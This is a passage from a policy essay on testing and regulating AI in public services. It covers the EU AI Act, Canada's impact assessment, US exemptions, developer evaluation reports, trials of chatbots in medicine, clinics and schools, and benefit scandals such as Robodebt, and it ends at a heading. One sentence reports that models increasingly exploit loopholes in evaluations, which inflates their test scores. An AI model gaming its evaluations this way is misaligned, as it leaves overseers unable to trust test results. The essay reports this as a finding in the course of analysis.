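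The Act has its own version of the "principal basis" problem. It lists systems for deciding who is eligible for public benefits as high-risk, but a provider can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk and, for example, only does preparatory work for a human assessment. A provider might well describe a summariser that way. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their health or behaviour. Estimating a claimant's capacity for work would be profiling, but it is less clear whether condensing a medical file would be.

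A general-purpose chatbot bought for office work is not a high-risk system, but under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of such a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A council would take on those duties if it decided to assess benefit claims with its chatbot. If one caseworker quietly starts using the chatbot this way, the council may not know that it has these duties.

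Most of these requirements are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits, policing and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. High-risk systems that public authorities already have in service by then generally have until August 2030 to comply. Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards were not ready. Data-protection law and the Act's prohibitions still apply, but a European agency can deploy a benefits system today without the assessment in Article 27.

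The Act is stricter than M-25-21 on trials. A provider that tests a listed high-risk system in real conditions before putting it on the market needs an approved plan and the informed consent of the people involved, though the consent requirement has an exception for law enforcement. The trial can last six months and be extended once for another six, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

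### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that assist human judgement as well as those that replace it, so an agency could not exempt the summariser just because an examiner makes the decision. Before putting a system into production, officials complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which asks more than 100 questions about the decision, the people it affects, the data and the planned safeguards. The resulting score places the system on one of four impact levels.

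| Level | Share of the maximum impact score | Who can make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | The system |
| II | 26–50% | The system |
| III | 51–75% | A human |
| IV | 76–100% | A human |

Higher levels also require outside peer review, fuller explanations and approval by more senior officials. Good safeguards can lower the score. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for mitigation deducts 15% from its impact score, which would take a system from 55% to about 47%, and so from Level III to Level II. Departments must publish the results. The method makes it easier for outsiders to see why two similar systems are on different levels, but officials still answer the questions about their own projects, often before they have much evidence.

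### Military and national security exemptions

M-25-21 does not apply to AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work, weapons and military command. The intelligence agencies are also exempt from the seven practices, although OMB encourages them to comply. The memo covers the Pentagon's other AI, so a model in a military hospital needs the same checks as one at Veterans Affairs, but the Pentagon does not have to list these systems publicly. For exempt systems, Vought refers readers to separate policies, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

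The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company uses them. If a police force also uses such a system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. Canada's directive also excludes national security systems. It covers only administrative decisions, so it would not apply to choosing a military target even without that exclusion.

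Each system of rules also has smaller exemptions. M-25-21 exempts most basic and applied research, the AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and Canada's directive exempts systems in test environments. These are easier to justify because nobody's benefits or liberty should depend on the output. The security exemptions, by contrast, cover some of the decisions where an error could do the most harm. Secrecy is a poor reason to exempt an agency from testing, though it is a reason not to publish the results. Some exempt bodies do test thoroughly under their own policies, but the public usually cannot tell which ones.

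### Tests and documents, but few measured effects

An agency can complete the required inventory entries and still reveal little about a system's effects, as ICE did with its face-recognition app, Mobile Fortify. The app went into use in May 2025, and its impact assessment was still unfinished in January 2026. By the department's summer update, the answer to the question about monitoring for harms to privacy and civil rights was "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the entry includes no monitoring results and no accuracy rate. ICE also stated that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which Customs and Border Protection operates.

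In February, GAO found that DHS's January AI inventory contained the required information. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the public could not assess the risks and effects of particular systems from DHS's AI inventory. Both can be right, because an agency can meet the reporting requirements without reporting how many people officers misidentified or what happened to them.

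M-25-21 refers to real-world outcomes in its sections on testing and impact assessments. But agencies may support the expected benefit with "qualitative analysis", and OMB dropped the previous memo's explicit requirement to assess whether performance differs between demographic groups. Europe's fundamental rights assessment is a forecast that deployers make before first use. The AI Act will also require providers to monitor their systems and report serious incidents. This should reveal some individual disasters, but it is less likely to reveal a one-point rise in wrong refusals, because no single case would look unusual.

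Canada goes furthest, because departments must monitor outcomes and publish information on how effectively a system meets the programme's objectives. But even a Canadian department can report faster decisions without comparing claimants whose files the system processed with similar claimants whose files it did not. An agency using the disability summariser could test it on old files, train its examiners, sign every form and keep its appeals process open, and still not know whether more disabled people were wrongly losing their benefits.

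## How much is known about the effects?

When a new model comes out, most of what an agency can learn about it comes from the developer. Independent researchers publish their own tests later, and a few have run randomised trials with patients, pupils or members of the public. These trials give much better evidence about effects on people than the developers' documents do, but they are rare and slow.

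### What developers report

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected 186 reports that developers had published when releasing a model, along with 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored each document from 0 to 3 on how much detail it gave about evaluations on each of seven subjects. A document got 0 if it didn't mention the subject, 1 if it mentioned it vaguely, 2 if it gave a concrete result but little about the method, and 3 if it described the evaluation well enough for readers to understand it properly.

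Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because a developer who ignored privacy got a 0, while a third party who never studied privacy was left out of the average. The table shows how often the release reports scored 0.

| Subject | Release reports scoring 0 |
|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% |
| Financial cost | 54% |
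| Environmental cost | 59% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% |
| Privacy | 83% |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 92% |

Only 61 of the 186 reports covered bias, but those scored about 2.1 on average. Most of the gap on bias therefore comes from developers who published nothing about it.

Outsiders can make up for some of this. Anyone with access to a model can test whether it stereotypes people or works less well in some languages. But they can't find out how much electricity the training used, or what the developer paid people to label the data, unless the developer discloses it. Reuel and colleagues found no third-party evaluations of labour conditions. They also found that outsiders mostly study popular American and Chinese models, so an agency that buys a less well-known one may find very little outside research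 on it.

Reporting on environmental impact has declined steeply. The average score fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Scores for reporting on bias fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter, the last in the data. Some quarters contain only a handful of models, but the decline also appears within individual companies. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its first two Llama models, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the data.

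The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said bias was "not a priority right now" and the political climate was a reason to downplay it. They added that developers often run such evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or regulation requires them. Another said companies keep quiet about the environment to avoid looking bad. Ten interviews are not many, but the environmental scores support these accounts, since developers who published these figures in 2022 knew how to produce them.

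Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail a document gave about an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. A badly designed bias test could get a 3 if the developer described it carefully. Their scores also left out effects on people and society that depend on how an organisation deploys the model, such as changes in inequality or trust. A developer could score 3 on every subject without publishing anything about whether the disability summariser leads to more wrong refusals. The developer could hardly report on that, since it doesn't know how the agency will use its model.

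### What the International AI Safety Report covers

The *International AI Safety Report*, the best-known review of the science, covers fewer of AI's societal effects than it used to. The 2025 edition dealt with bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues concentrate on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leave the broader concerns to other bodies, such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. This division is reasonable, but officials who rely on the 2026 edition for an overview will find chapters on jobs and human autonomy and none on discrimination.

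Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence as slow to emerge and difficult to assess, even for the risks they cover. For example, there are many documented cases of criminals using AI-generated content for scams and blackmail, but little systematic data on how common or severe these cases are. A government can therefore know that a harm exists without knowing whether its policy is making the harm more or less frequent.

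They also report that reliable testing before deployment has become harder, partly because models have become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, gives two reasons why tests fail to predict performance in practice: models get inflated scores, and test conditions differ from real ones. Even a score that isn't inflated may predict performance poorly if the test leaves out the people who will use the model.

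### Chatbots and medical decisions

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much difference those people make. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a sensible person should consider. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in Britain to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

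When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

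In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because users had left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description. Users also failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models offered 2.2 possible conditions on average, about a third of them correct, and the users' final lists were hardly more accurate. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

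Two common kinds of pre-deployment testing would have missed most of this. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient, the simulated patients found a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, nearly twice the rate for real people. The simulated results also did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

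The trial was artificial in some ways. The participants weren't ill, they received £2.25 each, and most of the scenarios involved common conditions. Sick people might describe their symptoms better because they are real, or worse because they are in pain. The models tested are also old. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but don't know whether people using them would do better. A chatbot that asked good follow-up questions might recover much of the missing information. Still, the trial is strong evidence that a company cannot establish that its chatbot does this without testing it on people.

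### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

Trained clinicians might use a model better than the public does. Penda Health, the chain of Nairobi clinics whose software warns clinicians about possible mistakes, has taken part in two large studies of clinicians using AI. The first, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), compared visits with and without the tool, called AI Consult. According to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda and OpenAI published those findings themselves. Penda had previously tried fixed decision trees, which couldn't handle the variety of patients, and an earlier assistant based on a language model, so the results are for a tool that an experienced organisation had spent years improving.

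The first study could not establish whether fewer errors made patients healthier. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of a family doctor. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients, and research assistants phoned each patient after three days and again after fourteen. The main outcome was "treatment failure", which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

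Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower in the AI group (odds ratio 0.77), but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, one of which supplied 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the control group.

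Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the effect was between 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients and one more. They conclude that any benefit is probably modest, which may be right, but 13 fewer would be a large improvement because only about 20 patients in 1,000 had a treatment failure. They designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, and it could easily miss a smaller one. It was even less able to measure the worst outcomes. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went into hospital, and detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The researchers decided not to extend the trial.

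Doctors who reviewed records of 2,000 visits gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of clinicians with the AI. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost about 4 cents. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the main results, and it leaves out the software's other costs.

The clinicians often didn't make good use of the advice. When experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings, they rated 92% safe and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of these cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 716 cases, most of which must have involved safe advice. The British participants also had good suggestions and didn't use them.

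A trial can also miss real successes. A Michigan Public radio report (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh in a baby's chest and credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. A case like this could change a child's life without affecting a two-week failure rate. But nobody would have noticed a child whose clinician stopped looking because the software showed no warning, so there is no equivalent story about one. Counting both kinds of case requires a large control group.

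The trial has other limits. Penda already audits its clinicians' work, so the AI had less room to improve care than it might in a worse-run clinic. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda, although the callers and the doctors who judged the outcomes did not know which patients had been in the AI group. The trial is fairly good evidence that the tool improves a clinic's records and doesn't cause frequent harm in the first two weeks. It provides little evidence on rare harms, and none on whether clinicians who rely on the tool become worse at diagnosis, a possibility that Agweyu and colleagues raise.

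### Mathematics practice in Turkey

Loss of skill is easier to study in a school, where pupils already take tests on their own. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. The trial involved about fifty classes and four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the course, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

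In each session, pupils practised problems on material their teacher had already covered, then took a test without AI. One group practised with GPT Base, a GPT-4 chat interface much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints based on teachers' input and avoided giving away answers. The control group had only their notes and textbook.

| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with the control group | Test score without AI, compared with the control group |
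|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | No difference |

KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports these figures, which show how misleading performance with a tool can be. A school that looked only at the practice work would have concluded that both versions were a great success. The abstract of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working paper's original title, suggests that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". The later title adds "without guardrails", which is more accurate because the hints removed most of the harm, though they did not make pupils better at mathematics than those with a textbook.

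Four sessions are too few to show what years of use would do. Pupils might learn to use a chatbot more sensibly after a few bad test results, or they might fall further behind as each topic builds on the last.

Later research has partly supported the findings. FutureEd, an education think tank, describes a June 2026 working paper, "Faster Completion, Less Learning", as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. Alp Sungu, one of the Turkish trial's researchers, has since run a trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a chain of private schools. The draft paper is titled "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching". Sungu told FutureEd that teachers were potentially letting AI produce their homework assignments and lesson plans with very little input, and that the results weren't good enough.

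*GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations*, a short second-hand summary from gentic.news, describes a more encouraging trial. A tutor based on GPT-4o chose practice problems to suit each pupil, and final test scores rose by 0.15 standard deviations. This does not contradict the Turkish result, because pupils still had to solve the problems the tutor chose, whereas GPT Base could solve problems for them. Together, the two trials suggest that the effect depends mostly on which part of the task the AI takes over.

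### Trials take longer than a model lasts

None of these trials tested a model released in 2026. The table compares the dates of the three main trials with the release date of the next major OpenAI model.

| Trial | OpenAI model tested | Data collected | Results published | Successor released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in Turkey | GPT-4 | Autumn 2023 | July 2024 as a working paper, 2025 in a journal | GPT-4o, May 2024 |
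| Medical decisions in Britain | GPT-4o | August to October 2024 | February 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 |
| Clinics in Kenya | GPT-4o | April to July 2025 | Summer 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 |

In each case the successor came out before the results. GPT-5 was released about three weeks after the last patient joined the Kenyan trial. PATH (2025), the health organisation that sponsored the trial, announced the trial's launch in March of that year, about 16 months before the results were published. Agweyu and colleagues accept the problem and call their findings a "temporal benchmark", a record of how one version performed at one time.

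Models can change a great deal over such a period. Bengio and colleagues report that in about a year, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from ones that take a programmer under 10 minutes to ones that take about half an hour. An official reading a trial from 16 months ago therefore has to guess how far the results still apply. Optimists who say the new model has fixed the problems will often be right, but so will sceptics who say nobody has shown this.

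Treating or testing people, however, accounted for little of the delay. The Kenyan researchers enrolled their patients in 12 weeks. They submitted the paper five months later, and the journal took more than five months to accept it. The British trial collected its data in eight weeks, and *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* appeared almost 16 months after that. A health service that ran its own trial could act on the results long before a journal published them, and researchers can post early drafts, as Bastani and her colleagues did. Drafts contain more mistakes, but waiting for the journal version can leave people without the results for months.

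An organisation can also keep using the version that researchers tested for as long as the developer sells it. The evidence then still applies, but users miss out on improvements. Neither keeping an older version nor publishing faster makes slow effects visible sooner. If examiners take five years to forget how to read a medical file, faster publishing won't reveal the loss after one year.

### Which findings should outlast the model

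The figures that describe a model's own answers will go out of date fastest. They include the 94.9% in the British trial, the 4% of serious warnings that experts in Kenya considered unsafe or inappropriate, and the contradictory advice about a headache. An agency choosing a model today should ignore them and run its own tests.

Findings about how people behave should stay valid longer, because people change more slowly than software. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and no new model will change that. A better model might compensate by asking the right questions, which could raise the 34.5% figure a lot. But it would still need to be tested with real patients to check that the questions work.

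Pupils seem even less likely to stop using AI as a shortcut as models improve, because a more capable model gives them more answers worth copying. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a statistical review of many studies, found no significant difference in learning between students who used different versions of a model, and suggests that coursework rarely needed the newer versions' extra abilities. The finding is weak evidence, because a real difference can fail to reach significance, but it fits the Turkish trial, where two tools built on the same model had very different effects. How a school sets up a chatbot may matter more than which model it buys. If so, evidence about a particular set-up could remain useful through several generations of models.

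The behaviour of the Kenyan clinicians is harder to extrapolate. They often failed to follow good advice, and Penda had worried before the first study that too many alerts would make clinicians stop paying attention. As warnings become more reliable, clinicians may follow them more often, including when they are wrong. A trial from 2025 would be a poor guide to how serious that over-reliance was.

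Small changes in rare harms and slow effects will remain hard to detect whichever model a tool runs on. None of these trials followed anyone for years, so an agency that has used a summariser since 2024 cannot learn from them whether its examiners could still manage without it.

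## What is the case for waiting?

Not knowing a tool's effects is not enough to justify delaying it. Public bodies rewrite forms and reorganise offices without trials, and few people object. Advocates of waiting therefore have to explain why mistakes with general-purpose AI would be worse than mistakes with these changes. Their four main reasons are that deployment is hard to undo, one model can repeat an error across a whole country, the people affected cannot refuse, and the agency that made the mistake controls the evidence of it.

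### Irreversibility

1. An agency that relies on a model gradually loses the staff, skills and contracts it would need to work without it.
2. Some of the harm to people, such as the effects of months without an income, is permanent.
3. Much of the harm comes to light only after the agency has lost the ability to go back.
4. So the agency should not start until it knows what the harm will be.

Some US agencies are in a worse position than the first premise implies. They lost staff first and are now using AI to fill the gaps, so their old way of working was partly gone before anyone had evaluated the new one.

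However, the third premise undermines the conclusion, because if a harm comes to light only through use, an agency could wait ten years and learn nothing about it. Irreversibility is a better argument against adopting a tool quickly and everywhere than against using it at all (economists have formal models of when irreversibility justifies waiting). An agency can go back to working without the tool if its examiners still read a share of the files in full. Delay can also do permanent harm, since a claimant who dies before the agency reaches a decision gains nothing from a better process later.

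### Scale

1. Human examiners differ, so their mistakes differ too.
2. A single model makes the same mistake in every office that uses it.
3. So relying on one model makes very large errors more likely, even if the average error rate stays the same.

Suppose 100 examiners each decide 1,000 valid claims a year, and each examiner's rate of wrong refusals typically differs from the expected rate by 5 percentage points (one standard deviation). If these differences are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the total number of wrong refusals is typically $1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times \sqrt{100} = 500$ away from the expected number. If all 100 examiners instead follow one model whose error rate is just as uncertain, the total is typically $1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 100 = 5{,}000$ away. The expected number of wrong refusals is the same in both cases, but a disastrously high number is much more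 likely when everyone follows one model.

A shared error can also go uncorrected on appeal. A second examiner may well find the nurse's note that the first overlooked, but not if both read the same summary and it omits the note.

On the other hand, a shared error is easier to correct. If someone discovers that the model leaves out evidence of chronic pain, the agency can change the prompt and reopen the affected claims. Retraining 100 examiners who each overlook different things could take years. The variety among examiners also does little to help a claimant whose income depends on which examiner opens the file.

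This reply works only if someone finds the error. An agency can notice when one examiner refuses twice as many claims as her colleagues. But if every office uses the same model, the agency has nothing to compare it with unless it keeps a control group.

### Consent

Scientists can make mistakes in a laboratory without much blame because the mistakes stay there. Krohn and Weyer (1994), in *Society as a laboratory*, argue that this freedom depends on experiments being reversible, easy to interrupt or too small to matter outside. When people learn about a technology by putting it into operation, society bears the consequences of the errors.

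One example is dioxin, a highly poisonous by-product of some herbicides. In 1957 the German company Boehringer warned other manufacturers about it and told them how to reduce it. The American company Dow filed the letter and forgot it. Production grew, and from 1961 the United States sprayed such herbicides over Vietnam for a decade without asking the people who lived there. Data that researchers collected there helped establish that the chemicals caused birth defects.

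Applied to AI, the argument is:

1. Using a technology on people when its effects are unknown is in effect an experiment on them.
2. It is wrong to experiment on people without their consent.
3. A benefits claimant or a prisoner cannot refuse.
4. So agencies should not use AI on such people until its effects are known.

Krohn and Weyer do not draw this conclusion themselves. They think that some knowledge can be obtained only through use, and that experiments in society have become unavoidable. But they call something an experiment only if it has a hypothesis, arrangements for observing the effects, and an organised research process. Kroes, in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, goes further and denies that introducing a technology into society is an experiment in the scientific sense. An agency that switches on a summariser without a control group seems to be in a worse position than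 an experimenter, because it exposes its claimants to the risks of an experiment without anyone getting the results.

The second premise is the weakest. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) argues that individual consent is the wrong standard for new technology. It is often impossible to identify everyone affected, and requiring consent from all of them would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to others. People also cannot give informed consent to risks that nobody knows about. He instead proposes 16 conditions derived from medical ethics. The table applies some of them to the disability summariser.

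| Van de Poel's condition | What it could mean for the summariser |
|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn about the risks | The agency has already tested the tool on closed claims and studied how examiners use it |
| Monitoring, and willingness to stop | Someone compares refusals with and without the tool, and has the authority to switch it off |
| Gradual expansion | The agency starts with one office |
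| No lock-in | Some examiners continue to work from whole files |
| Approval by a democratically legitimate body | The legislature, or a body accountable to it, has agreed to the use |
| People know about the experiment and can withdraw | Claimants can ask for an examiner who does not use the summary |
| Protection for vulnerable people | The first trial excludes claimants who would struggle to appeal |
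| Reversal of harm, or compensation | The agency reopens wrong refusals and pays the arrears with something for the hardship |

Van de Poel treats these as strong moral reasons that others can sometimes outweigh, and warns against using them as a checklist. They also weaken the third premise. A claimant cannot leave the benefits agency, but the agency can let her opt out of the summary. That would be easy, although people who opt out may differ from those who stay, so researchers should choose the control group at random from the claimants who stay. A prisoner, however, may worry that refusing will count against him if the staff who use the tool also influence his release. His decision not to opt out would therefore not be good evidence of consent.

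The consent argument also applies to existing processes, not only to new tools. Oakley, in *Experimentation and social interventions*, cites a 1932 remark by the social reformers Sidney and Beatrice Webb that far more experimentation goes on in society than in any other laboratory. Claimants never consented to the existing process either, and the agency may never have tested it. But people have had years to discover its faults, which is why van de Poel defines a technology as experimental when there is little experience of operating it.

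### Power

1. The agency that deploys a model decides what to record, test and publish.
2. Evidence of failure would embarrass the agency and might cost it money.
3. So harm can continue long after people inside the agency suspect it.
4. So outsiders should see good evidence before deployment, while the agency still needs their approval.

Agencies would still control the evidence if they delayed deployment. An agency can report a test before deployment as selectively as it reports results afterwards, and it also keeps the records of its human decisions. Giving independent reviewers access to the evidence is a more direct remedy. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which investigated a failed benefits system, recommended that agencies make their algorithms available to independent experts. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions and a legal duty for officials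 to help the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government.

The argument still has some force, because an outside body has the most influence before the agency signs a contract. After that, accepting a bad result means the agency must admit that it wasted money.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme aimed to recover overpaid benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the scheme took a person's annual pay from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If the average was higher, the agency demanded money back unless the person could show that they had not under-reported.

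Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claims benefits for the other half and truthfully reports no income. The system spreads her annual pay of A$26,000 evenly, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and so counts A$1,000 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. An expert who examined averaging for the royal commission points out on Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

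Officials had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often after the person had agreed the figure was right, according to extracts from the commission's report reposted by Self-Employed Australia. Robodebt applied averaging automatically when people did not supply other acceptable information.

*Accountability and justice*, a Senate inquiry's report, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The scheme pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a government statement, puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000. Some people went without food, and some died by suicide. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026)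 reports that a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants in June 2026. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, about three times the amount it pursued.

Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, and public criticism was widespread by the end of 2016, but the averaging continued until November 2019. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully. The commission applied the civil standard of proof and cleared the other four people it investigated of corruption. SBS News reported that a separate inquiry found 12 current and former officials had broken their code of conduct a total of 97 times, and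 that one of them had created a culture that stopped staff from properly raising problems.

Robodebt is therefore strong evidence for the argument from power but weaker evidence that governments need to wait for research, because the government already knew the most important fact and did not act on it.

### MiDAS

Michigan's MiDAS software, which checked unemployment claims for fraud, was designed to operate without human oversight, according to Bridge Michigan. It flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and when the state reviewed some of those cases, it found that 93% had been wrongly flagged, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

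The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives results for what seems to be a different batch of cases from the one behind the 93% figure. Staff had reviewed 14,454 fraud findings and overturned 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter and inferred that they were working in weeks when they claimed to be unemployed. Australia's Robodebt scheme made almost the same mistake at about the same time.

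A reversal did not always prove that the claimant was innocent, because staff overturned the averaged cases unless an employer supplied weekly wages, and many employers were slow to cooperate. But the agency had accused these people of fraud without evidence to support the accusation. According to Bridge Michigan, the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims. By August 2017 the state had finished its review and was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

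Michigan stopped the automatic fraud rulings in August 2015, less than two years after they began, but replacing the software took far longer. In December 2023 the agency's director, Dale (2023), wrote that it was working with the consultancy Deloitte on a $78 million replacement. She blamed the old system on a previous governor, so she had a political reason to stress its faults, but the date shows that the state still depended on it a decade after launch. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) also acknowledged that the ageing system and its own dependence on the vendor had made necessary changes harder.

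### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the years up to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay all the childcare benefit they had received. An early estimate put the number at about 26,000. Repayments could reach tens of thousands of euros, and some families lost their homes.

From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score the risk that an application was wrong, and staff examined the applications with the highest scores. The data-protection authority later found that the model had used whether an applicant was Dutch as a risk indicator, which was unlawful and discriminatory. However, many of the victims' cases began with investigations of childcare agencies rather than with the model's scores.

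Parents in one of the best-known cases lost their benefits in 2014. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority over that case in 2017, but a parliamentary inquiry did not report on the wider scandal until December 2020. The government resigned the following month.

Much of the damage came from how officials and courts interpreted the law. A parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs could be made to repay the whole benefit. A more accurate model would have flagged fewer innocent families for investigation, but the penalty would have been just as severe.

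### What a small trial would have shown

Before accusing anyone, Michigan could have checked 100 of its first fraud findings against week-by-week wages from employers. With a true error rate of 47.5%, there was a 95% chance that the check would find roughly 38 to 57 errors. Even with a true rate of only 20%, the chance of finding fewer than ten would have been well under 1%. The same check on fortnightly pay would have exposed Robodebt's averaging. In the Netherlands, officials could have investigated a random sample of families alongside the high-scoring ones and compared the results by nationality. This would probably have revealed the unequal selection, though not the harshness of the repayment rules.

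Small trials can detect errors this large, though not a one-point fall in the success rate of disability claims. The old scandals therefore strongly support running a small, inexpensive trial before deployment, but they give little reason to postpone use until researchers have followed a whole population for years.

A pilot alone is not enough. Robodebt's pilot began in April 2015, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, and the scheme expanded anyway. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that an assistant director in the responsible department had objected in 2014 that the proposal was going forward without testing. A useful trial has to compare the system's findings with people's actual earnings, and someone outside the project needs to see the result.

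### Limits of the comparison

None of the three systems used general-purpose AI. Robodebt used simple arithmetic to average people's pay, and the averaging would have been unlawful if a clerk had done it by hand. Even the best language model would have produced the same debts if told to use that method. The scandals also involved official accusations, whereas most of today's language models draft or summarise and leave the decision to a person.

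General-purpose AI could do better or worse. A model that read payslips might detect that someone had worked for only half the year. But averaging was a single rule that anyone could check once they knew about it, and no such rule determines what a language model leaves out of a summary. Publishing the algorithm, as the royal commission recommended, would therefore help outsiders less. They would need to compare the summaries with the original files.

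### The human baseline

Waiting allows existing bad decisions to continue. If a summariser would reduce wrong refusals by one percentage point by helping examiners overlook less, each year of delay does as much harm as a year of using a tool that increases wrong refusals by one point. The harm from delay attracts less attention because nobody holds an inquiry into a tool that an agency did not use. People have long made the same complaint about slow approval of new drugs.

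A demand for complete evidence can also block any change. If an agency has never measured how often its examiners wrongly refuse a claim, its human process would fail the standard it sets for the AI.

Both points are good objections to waiting indefinitely, but they don't show that a particular tool is better than the people it helps or replaces. An agency that doesn't know its error rate has no basis for saying that AI will lower it. It can start measuring that rate without AI, and without putting claimants at risk, by giving the same closed files to two examiners and having a panel of experts review the cases where they disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree. The agency might also find a cheaper improvement, such as a better form or more time per file. Comparing the AI with that improvement would be fairer than comparing it with the current process.

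### When lack of evidence becomes a reason not to regulate

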